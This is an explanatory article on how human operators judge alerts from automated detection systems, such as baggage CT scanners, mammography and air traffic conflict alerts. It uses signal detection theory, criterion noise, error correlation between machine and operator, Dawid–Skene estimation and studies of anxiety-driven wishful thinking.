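# Human judgement in automated detection systems: noise, bias and oversight

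## How a detection loop works and how its errors are counted

Many detection systems look for something that is nearly always absent, such as explosives in a suitcase, a tumour on a scan or an intruder in a computer network. A machine measures each case and raises an alert on some of them, and a person then interprets the alert. In this *detection loop*, the machine and the person together decide whether the condition of interest is present. The *operator* is the person whose judgement the loop uses, such as a radiologist, a security screener or an analyst reading security alerts. Operators and machines both make errors, so measuring a loop's performance requires counting both. Statisticians and psychologists developed a shared way of counting both, called signal detection theory, in the early 1950s, and its terms are still used.

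### One suitcase, from scanner to aircraft

Checked baggage screening at US airports is a good example because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees it, publishes its design rules. TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015) describes a bag's route. TSA has since replaced that edition (the notice for version 8.0 is on HSToday, a homeland-security news site), but a system that opened in February 2026 still works in the same stages.

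A conveyor carries the suitcase through a CT scanner, which takes the measurement. Software analyses the image and, in effect, scores how closely the bag's contents resemble an explosive. If the score stays under a threshold, the bag goes on to the aircraft and nobody looks at the image. If the score passes the threshold, the machine raises an alert. The bag keeps moving while its image goes to a separate viewing room, where an operator typically has at most 45 seconds to mark it clear or not clear (planners assume an average of 20 seconds). If the operator does not clear the bag, it goes to a second officer, who calls up the image again, locates the object and tests it for traces of explosive. If something still looks wrong after that, the officer usually refers it to the police.

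When the 45 seconds run out without a decision, the bag counts as not cleared. If it counted as cleared instead, the same scanner and staff would open fewer bags and let more real threats through.

TSA keeps the true alarm and clearance rates secret. Airport Improvement (2026), a trade magazine, gives rough figures for the system that opened in February: nearly 95% of bags pass without additional screening, and officers touch less than 1%. Out of 1,000 bags, the scanner flags about 50 and officers open fewer than 10, so operators at their screens dismiss more than four in five alerts.

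The last stage of the loop is feedback. In ordinary work, operators can learn a good deal about their false alarms but very little about their misses. An officer who opens a suitcase after an alert finds out whether the alert was right. A suitcase that the scanner or the operator clears goes into the hold unopened, so a wrong clearance normally goes unnoticed unless the threat becomes apparent later.

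### Where the operator stands

The baggage operator reviews alerts. If the operator sees only what the machine flags, the loop can never catch more real cases than the machine does. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, set up two versions of the job for student volunteers in a simulated subway checkpoint. In one version, the students saw every X-ray image with the machine's advice ("Danger" or "Safe") beneath it. In the other, the display hid the images marked "Safe". Thirty of every 100 bags held a weapon or blade, and the least reliable of the machines marked nine of those 30 as safe. A careful student could find those nine only in the version that showed every image.

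Air traffic controllers work in parallel with software that monitors the same radar traffic and warns of aircraft on converging paths, so either can detect a conflict first. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined recordings of working controllers at 22 US facilities, covering 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. When controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. They did not respond to many alerts, including 62% of conflict alerts at the centres that handle cruising traffic, and none of the alerts without a response ended in an operational error. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), by the same team, points out that controllers also delay on purpose until they have more information. A late response to an alert is therefore weak evidence that the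 controller overlooked something.

In a third arrangement, the operator judges first and the machine works from those judgements. Suppose a health agency runs a program that reads the diagnoses doctors enter each day and signals an outbreak when the pattern shifts. The program's only data are the doctors' decisions, so if doctors become more willing to diagnose influenza, the data look just as they would if influenza had spread.

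### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each decision has one of four results, whichever position the operator takes. A hit is a real case that the detector reports, and a miss is a real case that it passes over. A false alarm is a harmless case that it reports, and a correct rejection is a harmless case that it passes over. The *hit rate* is the share of real cases reported as real, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases reported as real. Subtracting the hit rate from one gives the miss rate, and subtracting the false alarm rate from one gives the correct rejection rate.

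Before counting false alarms, one has to decide whether to count the machine's or the whole loop's, and what qualifies as a real case. TSA told a National Academies committee that its main concern was the scanner's own false alarms, in which the machine wrongly sends a bag on to a human screener. Such an error takes an operator some seconds if the operator then clears the bag, whereas a false alarm by the whole loop means opening the suitcase. The definition of a real case also affects the count. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance or unnecessary. The aircraft were on the projected paths, so these alerts were hits under the software's own rules, but they worked like false alarms for the controller, who learned nothing useful from them.

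Reducing the two rates to a percentage of correct answers can make one person look worse than another who is equally good at telling two categories apart. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two imaginary people who have to tell faces they have studied from new ones. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, and so gets 84% right. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and gets 74% right. Both separate old faces from new equally well, but the second person says "old" more readily.

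Signal detection theory pulls these two things apart. It treats the evidence in each case as a single number. Harmless cases produce values scattered around a low average and real cases produce values scattered around a higher one, and the two bell curves overlap, which is why errors occur at all. *Sensitivity*, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the amount of evidence the detector demands before it reports a case, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Nobody can observe the curves inside an operator's head, but the two rates are enough to recover both quantities. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas:

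d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(95%) is about 1.64. Both people in the face test have a d' of about 2, but the first has a criterion of 0 and the second about −1. A negative criterion means the person is ready to report on weak evidence, and a positive one means the person is cautious.

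These formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide, which is often not true of real data. They also treat the criterion as fixed, whereas a person's criterion varies from case to case (*criterion noise*). The formulas are still adequate as a first description of a machine.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which give it a high d' of 3.29 and a criterion of 0. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the cases it checks is real. This share is the *base rate*. These figures are invented, and the actual base rate for bombs in luggage is probably lower.

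Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real. The machine flags 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, or 4,995, which brings the total to 5,090 alerts. The *predictive value* of an alert is the probability that a flagged case is real, which here is 95/5,090, or about 1.9%.

Odds give the same result faster. Before the scan, the odds are 999 to 1 against a real case. An alert is 19 times as likely for a real case as for a harmless one (95% versus 5%), so dividing 999 by 19 gives the odds after an alert, about 53 to 1 against. The alert is strong evidence, but the case is still almost certainly harmless. The lack of an alert is also informative, since only about one in 19,000 of the 94,910 cases without one is real.

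A machine's predictive value, the share of its alerts that are real, depends on where it is used, so laboratory figures are easy to misread. Zhou's best machine had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With weapons in 30% of the bags, it raised 34 alerts per 100 bags, of which 27, or 79%, were real. If only one bag in 1,000 held a weapon, the same machine's predictive value would be 0.9%. Accuracy is an even worse summary, because at that rate a machine that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, an experiment with airport screeners, recommends describing a machine by d' and predictive value instead, partly because the screeners followed alerts less when fewer of them were real.

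### Where the criterion should sit

One response to 4,995 false alarms is to raise the threshold. Whether that is wise depends on what the errors cost. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best setting from a simple comparison. Reporting a case is worth it when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. That happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely from a real case as from a harmless one, where

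β = (odds against a real case) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Under the two equal bell curves, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is the evidence multiplied by d'. Setting it equal to ln(β) gives the criterion with the lowest expected cost:

c* = ln(β) / d'

(Landy's own version has an extra d'/2, because he measures from the average of the harmless cases and not from the midpoint.) Rare cases push the criterion up and costly misses push it down, and the effects add. Dividing by d' means that a sharper detector should let both considerations move it less. For the machine above, with the base rate held at one in 1,000, three views of the costs give three very different machines:

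| A miss costs as much as | Best criterion c* | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 2.10 | 32% | 0.009% | 78% |
| 999 false alarms | 0 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 false alarms | −0.70 | 99% | 17% | 0.6% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. A detection system whose alerts are mostly real is easy to build if its owner accepts missing two thirds of the real cases.

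A criterion is therefore biased only relative to a base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. The bias is the distance between c and c*, so a c of 0 is not necessarily unbiased. Locke and Robinson reanalysed a laboratory task in which volunteers told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for a correct "high". With a d' of 3.5, the best criterion was about −0.4. Volunteers without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, so they favoured the better-paid answer, but by less than they should have.

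Outside the laboratory the calculation is harder to use. Landy describes airport screeners and radiologists as under opposing pressures, since the rarity of real cases favours a strict criterion and the harm of a miss favours a lenient one. People have no agreed measure of the harm of a missed tumour, and two people who weigh it differently will disagree about whether the same radiologist is biased. The formula also treats the harm of a false alarm as constant, which is doubtful when a few operators share a queue and each extra alert takes time from the others. In practice the threshold probably depends a good deal on the number of staff at the screens.

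### Why keep a person in the loop

The table gives part of the answer. If misses are very harmful, the machine's criterion has to be low and most of its alerts will be false. A second look that takes little effort makes the low criterion practical. The operator who takes that look starts with odds of 53 to 1, much better than the 999 to 1 the machine faced.

The second look is worth having only if the operator adds something. Allendoerfer and colleagues note that an alerting system typically has less information than its user about the overall situation; for example, a controller may have already told one of the pilots to turn. Zhou's experiment measured the operator's contribution in a simpler setting. When students saw every image with plain "Danger" or "Safe" advice, the pair's d' exceeded the machine's alone by about 70% for the weakest machine, 41% for the middle one and 11% for the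 best. These figures come from six students per machine, and Zhou had excluded a participant whose accuracy fell below the machine's, which makes the human contribution look larger. Still, one would expect the gain to shrink as the machine approaches the operator's own ability.

Accountability is a separate reason for keeping a person in the loop, and it does not weaken as machines improve. Someone has to answer for a bag allowed onto the aircraft or a scan filed as normal, and a machine cannot. Zhou, drawing on earlier research on automation, describes the result as fewer operators who carry more responsibility for harder final decisions. Law and official procedure also establish that person's role. TSA's design assigns the on-screen decision to its own officers. Under European rules, according to CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for security research, a screener may review cabin-baggage images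 for no more than 20 minutes without a break.

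## The operator as a noisy sensor: how human error is modelled and measured

The machine with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate flagged 5,090 of 100,000 cases, and 95 of those alerts were real. Suppose an operator looks at every alert and either confirms or dismisses it. The usual way to predict the result is to treat the operator as one more sensor, with a hit rate, a false alarm rate, a d' and a criterion. This model leaves out a lot about people, but it can help locate what is wrong with an operator's decisions and estimate how much it matters.

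### Three faults and what they cost

An operator can fall short in three ways. With *low sensitivity*, the operator struggles to tell real cases from harmless ones, perhaps because the image is poor or the training was short. With a *shifted criterion*, the operator tells them apart well enough but requires too much or too little evidence before confirming a case. With *criterion noise*, the amount of evidence the operator requires varies at random from one case to the next, even if the average is right, so the operator might clear an image and flag the same image five minutes later.

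A steady operator with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% (hypothetical figures again) has a d' of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. On average, this person confirms 85.5 of the 95 real alerts and about 500 of the 4,995 false ones. Of the alerts the operator confirms, 14.6% are real, up from 1.9% of all alerts before the operator's review.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for this operator is −0.25, slightly more lenient than 0. The odds against a real case are now about 53 to 1, so β is 0.53. Dividing its logarithm, −0.64, by 2.56 gives −0.25. The table compares that setting with each of the faults. The last column adds up the operator's own errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

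| Operator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, criterion −0.25 | 94% | 15% | 89.0 | 756 | 1,350 |
| Steady, criterion 0 | 90% | 10% | 85.5 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Steady, criterion +0.5 | 78% | 3.7% | 74.4 | 187 | 2,250 |
| Criterion noise of 0.75 around 0 | 85% | 15% | 80.5 | 762 | 2,210 |
| Steady, criterion 0, but d' of 2.05 | 85% | 15% | 80.5 | 762 | 2,210 |

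The strict operator in the third row misses 21 real cases, compared with 9 or 10 for the operator in the second row. More than a quarter of the strict operator's confirmed alerts are real, so a supervisor who sees only needless bag searches would be pleased. The noisy operator misses more real cases and causes more needless searches than the steady one.

The strict and the noisy operator cost about the same but need different remedies. Persuading the strict operator to move their criterion to −0.25 reduces the cost to 1,350. The noisy operator's best average criterion is −0.39, and moving there only reduces the cost to about 2,050. Instructions and incentives can move a criterion, but reducing noise requires something that keeps the criterion steady, such as reference images or a written rule.

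### Telling noise from low sensitivity

The last two rows of the table are identical, and this is a general problem. An operator confirms a case when the evidence minus the criterion is above zero. If both vary independently, their variances add, so a criterion with standard deviation σ stretches the spread from 1 to √(1+σ²) and leaves the distance between the two averages as it was. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, derive the consequence for equally wide curves:

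effective d' = d' / √(1+σ²)

If the criterion varies with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.75, measured sensitivity (d′) is divided by √(1 + σ²) = 1.25 and falls from 2.56 to 2.05. The measured criterion shrinks by the same factor, so an operator whose criterion averages +0.5 appears to have one of +0.4. A single pair of hit and false alarm rates cannot distinguish criterion noise from low sensitivity. Mueller and Weidemann (2008) add in *Decision noise* that this noise can hide real criterion shifts from analysts.

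Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate noise in the evidence from noise in the criterion. They had 19 students study a list of words and then judge sets of one, two or four words that were either all old or all new. Averaging over several words should reduce the noise in the evidence but not the noise in the criterion, because the student uses only one criterion for each set. If the criterion were perfectly steady, sensitivity should double from one word to four. It rose from 0.64 to 1.10, a factor of 1.7, and the team concluded that criterion noise was substantial.

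That conclusion is disputed. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013), in *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory*, defend an earlier reanalysis of the same data and a new experiment, which led them to doubt that criterion noise adds much to models of word memory. Benjamin (2013) answers in the subtitle of *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* that it is almost everywhere one looks. The case for criterion noise seems stronger outside memory research. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment on judging line lengths in which the criterion varied more than the evidence did and focused attention reduced the variation. These participants were all laboratory volunteers, so the σ of 0.75 in the table is only a plausible value for a working screener.

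More recent work uses the order of the answers. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, model the criterion as drifting slowly, with each value equal to a fraction *a* of the previous one plus random noise. They simulated people whose answers had no influence on the next answer, but who still seemed to repeat themselves because a spell of leniency produces a run of "yes" answers. Low sensitivity alone produces no such runs, so the runs provide information about the drift.

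The model can recover a person's drift from about 500 decisions if it pools data from many people. Fitted to 20 volunteers with 2,790 decisions each, it gave values of *a* between 0.81 and 0.96. A lapse into strictness fades by half within about three cases at the lowest value and 17 at the highest. If baggage screeners drift in a similar way, a strict spell could affect a whole batch of bags.

A more direct method is to show people the same case again. If all of the variation in the evidence came from the images, the steady operator with a d' of 2.05 would give the same answer every time, and the noisy operator in the table would contradict themselves on about 16% of images. In practice, some of the variation also arises inside the observer, so inconsistency puts only an upper limit on criterion noise. To separate the two sources of inconsistency, researchers collect confidence ratings over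 several passes through the same material.

### When the machine and the operator make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. That is optimistic when both use the same X-ray, because a dense block of cheese that the software flags as an explosive may well look like one to the operator too.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) gives a mathematical model in which the automated monitor and the human are two noisy channels that report on the same underlying state, with partly correlated noise. A harmless case becomes an alert only if its evidence looked strong to the machine, and when the noise is correlated, that evidence tends to look strong to the operator as well. The harmless cases that reach the operator therefore tend to be the ones that are hardest to dismiss.

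Correlated noise greatly increases false confirmations. If the steady operator keeps a criterion of 0 and the correlation between the two sets of noise is 0.5, the operator still raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless cases drawn at random, but confirms 39% of the harmless cases the machine has flagged. False confirmations rise from 500 to about 1,940, and the share of confirmed alerts that are real drops from 14.6% to 4.3%. Even a correlation of 0.25 gives about 1,080 false confirmations. The operator also confirms slightly more real cases, 87 instead of 85.5, because the misses overlap too.

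An operator's score on a test of ordinary cases can therefore overstate how well they judge alerts. This operator's d' would be 2.56 on ordinary cases but is about 1.66 on the alerts alone. To find out what the second look contributes, a manager has to measure it on the machine's alerts.

In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had participants watch a system for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm had the same, partly separate or fully separate information. The more their information overlapped, the lower the pair's sensitivity, and in the overlapping conditions the alarm was not always worth having. Elvers and Elrif thought those conditions were most like real life.

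Sorkin and Woods also found that the best setting for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and operator together. In the running example, one case in 1,000 is real and a miss counts as 100 false alarms. When the machine works alone, its weighted errors total about 2,670 per 100,000 cases at its best criterion, +0.70, against 5,500 at a criterion of 0. Adding an operator whose errors are independent of the machine's, and whose criterion suits the queue each setting produces, lowers the total to about 2,180 with the machine at +0.70 and about 1,850 with the machine at 0. The pair does better at 0 because the operator can undo the machine's false alarms but never sees the cases it misses.

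That gain requires more labour, because the lower setting sends the operator 5,090 alerts and the higher one 1,030. The lower setting is worthwhile only if the burden of checking an alert is less than about 8% of that of a full false alarm. That seems likely for a 20-second glance at a bag image and unlikely for a security analyst who needs half an hour per alert. Correlation and fatigue are also arguments against a low setting. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that the pair can beat the unaided human only when the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. Designers therefore need to know how operators handle a long queue before they choose the machine's setting, and Sorkin and Woods advise taking the operator's workload into account when making that choice.

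### Adding people to a network of instruments

Engineers who combine many sensors face the same problem on a larger scale. An instrument compares its reading with a fixed threshold. *On Integrating Human Decisions with Physical Sensors for Binary Decision Making* (2018), a mathematical study, models each human contributor's threshold as a random variable, so the designer knows only how thresholds are distributed, not what a particular person's threshold is on a particular occasion.

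The program that combines the reports averages over an operator's possible thresholds to get an overall hit rate and false alarm rate, then weights that operator's answer accordingly. A "yes" from the steady operator, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, multiplies the odds of a real case by 9. A "yes" from the operator with criterion noise of 0.75 multiplies them by about 5.6. The designer can then choose the instruments' fixed thresholds to complement the human ones, and the study found that a network of people and instruments could detect better than the instruments alone.

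If the randomness in thresholds comes from differences between people, each of whom keeps a fixed threshold, the program can learn the thresholds over time and recover much of the lost information. It cannot do this if each person's threshold changes from case to case. People also vary in how they combine the opinions of others. *Human-Machine Inference Networks For Smart Decision Making* (Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney, 2018) reports that in an earlier experiment people merged several decisions by rules that changed with circumstances, whereas the optimal rule always gives the same output for the same input. To account for this, the experimenters used a statistical model with separate layers for the individual, the crowd and the population.

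### Models with distorted costs and probabilities

Models with random thresholds describe an operator's inconsistency but don't explain its cause. Other models start from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and that they distort probabilities, typically giving small ones too much weight.

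Nadendla, Brahma and Varshney (2016) apply prospect theory to detection in *Towards the Design of Prospect-Theory based Human Decision Rules for Hypothesis Testing*. An ordinary detector minimises the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost. Their detector minimises the same sum after applying a weighting function to each probability and a value function to each cost. They call a person an optimist if the weighting function inflates probabilities and a pessimist if it shrinks them. These labels are confusing because inflating the probability of a loss is not optimism in the everyday sense. Hu and Zhu (2023) use the same weighting function but swap the labels in *Detection in Human-Sensor Systems Under Quantum Prospect Theory Using Bayesian Persuasion Frameworks*.

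Some of these people ignore the evidence altogether. Suppose that three quarters of cases are harmless, that the person replaces each probability with its square root, and that a correct answer feels like a loss of 1 and an error like a loss of 2. Always answering "harmless" has two possible outcomes, with a perceived loss of √0.75 × 1 + √0.25 × 2, or 1.87. Using the 90/10 evidence has four possible outcomes, with a perceived loss of 2.16. Square roots inflate small probabilities most, so the four smaller probabilities carry more total weight than the two larger ones, and ignoring the evidence feels like the smaller loss.

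Nadendla and colleagues state this as a theorem about every optimist who sees all outcomes as losses, but it does not hold for all of them. If a correct answer carries no loss and an error carries a loss of 1, the same square-root optimist has a perceived loss of 0.50 without the evidence and 0.43 with it, and so should look at the evidence. The printed theorem also has these optimists always choosing the less likely state, but in the derivation and the numerical example they choose the more likely one. In a queue where 98% of alerts are false and both kinds of error are equally bad, choosing the more likely state means dismissing every alert.

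Operators who dismiss everything are a real worry, and distorted weighting could produce this behaviour without any laziness. But neither paper fits its model to human decisions, and Nadendla and colleagues acknowledge that a typical person is neither of their two types. Experiments are needed to show how hopes and fears actually shift a person's criterion.

### How much experts disagree

Radiology has the best measurements of working operators, because many screening programmes have two people read each image. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms from 2013 to 2015, each read by two radiologists who could not see each other's verdict. The first reading led to 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, so the first reader had missed almost 12% of the cancers that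 the pair found. Cancer was found in 13% of the second reader's extra recalls and 21% of the first reader's recalls, as one would expect if the extra cases were more doubtful.

Individual radiologists also differ a good deal. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading by eight radiologists raised mean sensitivity (here the hit rate, not d') from 63.9% to 68.6%, with individual values between 62% and 77%. Two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. This suggests greater skill, but a lenient criterion could also produce a high hit rate, and distinguishing the two requires the false alarm rates as well.

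Readers disagree more often when an image can show many things at once. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, found three studies of CT scans after accidents in which the two readings differed in 26–37% of cases, and one study of abdominal CT in which they differed in 17%. Few of the differences affected patients. Doctors changed the treatment in 2.3% of cases in one of the accident studies and in 3% in the abdominal study. Two operators who each have a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and whose errors are independent, would disagree on 18% of cases, so quite competent readers could disagree about that often. The comparison is loose because a CT report is not a yes-or-no answer.

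In the mammography study, two years of follow-up helped to establish who was right. In many detection loops, nobody ever learns the truth about most cases, so a disagreement shows that someone is wrong but not who.

### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating readers' error rates when the correct answers are unknown, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. It treats a reader who often agrees with other good readers as probably good. The method estimates the correct answers from the readers' judgements, then uses those answers to estimate each reader's error rates. It uses the error rates to re-estimate the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

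Suppose operators A, B and C independently read the same 1,000 archived images, and nobody recorded which images showed a real threat. Their answers fall into these groups:

| A and B | C | Images | Probability of a threat by majority vote | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "threat" | "threat" | 245 | 100% | 99% |
| Both "threat" | "clear" | 165 | 100% | 98% |
| Split | "threat" | 90 | 100% | 60% |
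| Split | "clear" | 90 | 0% | 40% |
| Both "clear" | "threat" | 165 | 0% | 2% |
| Both "clear" | "clear" | 245 | 0% | 1% |

1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional truth, which makes 500 images threats and 500 clear.
2. Score each operator against it. A and B each get a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and C gets 67% and 33%.
3. Use those rates to work out the probability that each image shows a threat. When A and B split, their answers cancel out and only C's counts, so an image that C called a threat now has a probability of 67%, not 100%.
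4. Score the operators again, counting such an image as 0.67 of a threat and 0.33 of a harmless case. A and B move to 90% and 10%, and C drops to 61% and 39%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. C settles at 60% and 40%.

The majority vote overstated C's accuracy. Whenever A and B disagreed, C's answer decided the majority and was therefore scored as correct. The repeated estimates remove this advantage and put C's accuracy only slightly above chance.

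The method needs at least three operators when answers are yes or no. Three operators can produce eight patterns of answers, which give seven independent proportions, just enough to find the seven unknowns (two rates for each operator and the share of real cases). Two operators give only three proportions for five unknowns, so ordinary double reading is not enough without further assumptions. One must also assume that the operators are mostly better than chance, because a mirror-image solution, in which threats and clear cases are swapped and every operator is usually wrong, fits the answers equally well.

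The assumption most likely to fail is independence. If A and B trained together, or both saw the machine's mark on the screen, they will share errors, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy and C's dissent as error. This problem of correlated channels is harder to notice here because there are no known answers to check the estimate against. A thousand of the machine's alerts also contain only about 19 real ones, and even if we knew which ones they were, the standard error of a 90% hit rate would be about 7 percentage points. The method also averages over time, so it estimates an operator's effective rates but cannot show whether poor rates come from weak sensitivity or a shifting criterion.

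In *A Framework for Fusion of Human Sensor and Physical Sensor Data*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2013) compared this general kind of estimation, known as expectation-maximisation, with a standard test that takes each observer's error rates as known. They found that expectation-maximisation performed at best about as well as the standard test. An organisation that can measure operators against known answers, for instance by placing test cases in their normal work, should probably do so and keep the Dawid–Skene method for material nobody can check.

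### Where the comparison with a sensor breaks down

Tsai and colleagues were designing a disaster system in which volunteers with smartphones report smoke or floodwater that instruments have not covered. They treated the volunteers as sensors by assuming that each one had promised never to lie, observed independently and reported as requested, and that the system had learned each person's error statistics at registration. These assumptions are reasonable for someone reporting whether smoke is visible at a campsite, but each is less reasonable for someone who screens bags or reads scans for a living.

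An operator's error statistics go out of date because people learn and tire. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments in which volunteers moved their criterion according to how well they thought they had learned the material and how hard the false items seemed. They also cite a study in which patients with amnesia did worse than other volunteers on yes-or-no questions only in the later trials, which would fit a criterion that gets harder to remember as a session goes on. Vempaty and colleagues list stress, anxiety and fatigue among the effects that models of human decision-making could still include. A sensor engineer would correct for such changes by recalibrating often, but each recalibration takes operator time, and a model with a separate parameter for each influence soon needs more data than a single operator produces.

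An operator also has a stake in the answer, which can shift their threshold in a way that an instrument's does not. A radiologist may face a lawsuit over a missed tumour but hear nothing about a needless recall, and a screener may dread finding a bomb.

Unlike an instrument, an operator may behave differently if they suspect a test. They may look harder than usual, which would raise the measured d', or confirm more readily for fear of a recorded miss, which would lower the measured criterion. It therefore seems safer to treat the results of an announced test as an estimate of the operator's ability than of their routine performance.

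The last difference, which favours the person, is that operators often have side information about the event, beyond the observations they share with the instruments. A security analyst, for instance, may know that a strange login came from a colleague on holiday. The 2018 study of random thresholds includes a second case in which the human contributors have such information. Side information adds evidence and also makes the operator's errors less correlated with the machine's. In the running example, reducing that correlation from 0.5 to zero cut false confirmations from about 1,940 to 500, with no change in the operator's d' on ordinary cases.

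## How optimism and anxiety change what the operator reports

A screener can dread finding a bomb before anyone knows whether the threat is real. Economists call the pleasure or distress felt now about an outcome not yet known *anticipatory utility*. It can lead to *wishful thinking*, which means judging something less likely than the evidence warrants because it is unwelcome. A wishful operator sets too high a criterion for reporting threats. But anxious people sometimes report more threats, so it matters which tendency a given job encourages.

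### Why some optimism can be worth its price

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) gives a mathematical theory of why people would hold hopeful beliefs. In its model, well-being is the average over time of how good each moment feels, which depends partly on what the person expects of the future. A hopeful belief therefore makes the person feel better at once. But people in the model cannot believe one thing for comfort and act on another, so the same belief leads to worse decisions, which reduce well-being later. Their optimal beliefs are the ones that give the highest well-being after both effects.

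These beliefs are usually a little too optimistic. A slight error changes only close calls, where the wrong choice is barely worse than the right one. The comfort grows in proportion to the error, while the harm from bad decisions grows roughly with its square. For example, if a miss counts as 100 false alarms, the steady operator's errors total 1,350 at the best criterion setting. Moving the criterion up by 0.25 adds 100 to that total, and moving it up three times as far, by 0.75, adds 900, which is nine times as much.

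The theory predicts less bias when errors have worse consequences and more when the person has more to hope for or dread. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as unconscious, so people cannot correct for it by reminding themselves that they are optimists. They also assume that whoever enjoys the comfort of optimism bears the consequences of bad decisions, which is not true of most operators. A screener who wrongly clears a bag feels calmer, but the passengers bear most of the risk. This suggests that operators will be more optimistic than is good for the detection system, unless a miss also has consequences for them.

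### Measuring wishful thinking

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the idea with 1,714 volunteers. On each trial, a volunteer identified which of two kinds of pattern was shown and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. The volunteer knew beforehand that one kind, such as lines tilted to the left, could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. In the first four experiments, the shock or loss followed a third of these threatening patterns, within eight seconds of the answer. The answer did not affect whether it came, so volunteers had no practical reason to misreport what they saw. The threatening kind also changed during the experiment, so a general preference for answering "tilted right" could not distort the results.

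The team measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Task | Threat | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, in a laboratory | Judge the tilt of a briefly flashed grating | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221, online | Same as experiment 1 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426, online | Judge the overall tilt of eight gratings | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
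| 4 | 407, online | Judge whether more dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300, online | Judge the tilt of a grating | Loss of £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300, online | Judge the tilt of a grating | No gain of £0.50 | About −5 |

Across the first four experiments, volunteers identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap varied considerably between experiments, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against using it to predict the effect in any particular application. The gap may have been small in the shock experiment because the recruitment message mentioned shocks, which probably put off the people who feared them most.

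Two more mundane explanations do not fit the data well. One is that some volunteers believed their answers controlled the losses. But 81% answered a question about this correctly at the end, and their average gap was 8.3 points, against 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The other is that fear made people's answers more random. Accuracy should then have been clearly higher in rounds with no threat than in rounds with one. Instead, accuracy in the rounds with no threat was between the figures for harmless and threatening patterns, as one would expect if the threat mainly moved the criterion.

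The gap differed consistently between volunteers. Their gaps in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their gaps in the other half, and some volunteers showed the opposite tendency throughout.

### A formula for the gap, and where it fails

Engelmann and colleagues adapt the trade-off between comfort and accuracy to predict the size of the gap:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

- W is the gap between a person's belief in the right answer when the pattern is harmless and when it is threatening.
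- σ is how strongly the person feels anxiety about what is coming. (It has nothing to do with the σ of criterion noise.)
- q is the probability of the shock or loss once a threatening pattern has appeared, here one third.
- Z is how bad the shock or loss is.
- M is the prize for accuracy.
- λ is the mental cost of believing something other than what one saw, which rises as the evidence gets clearer.

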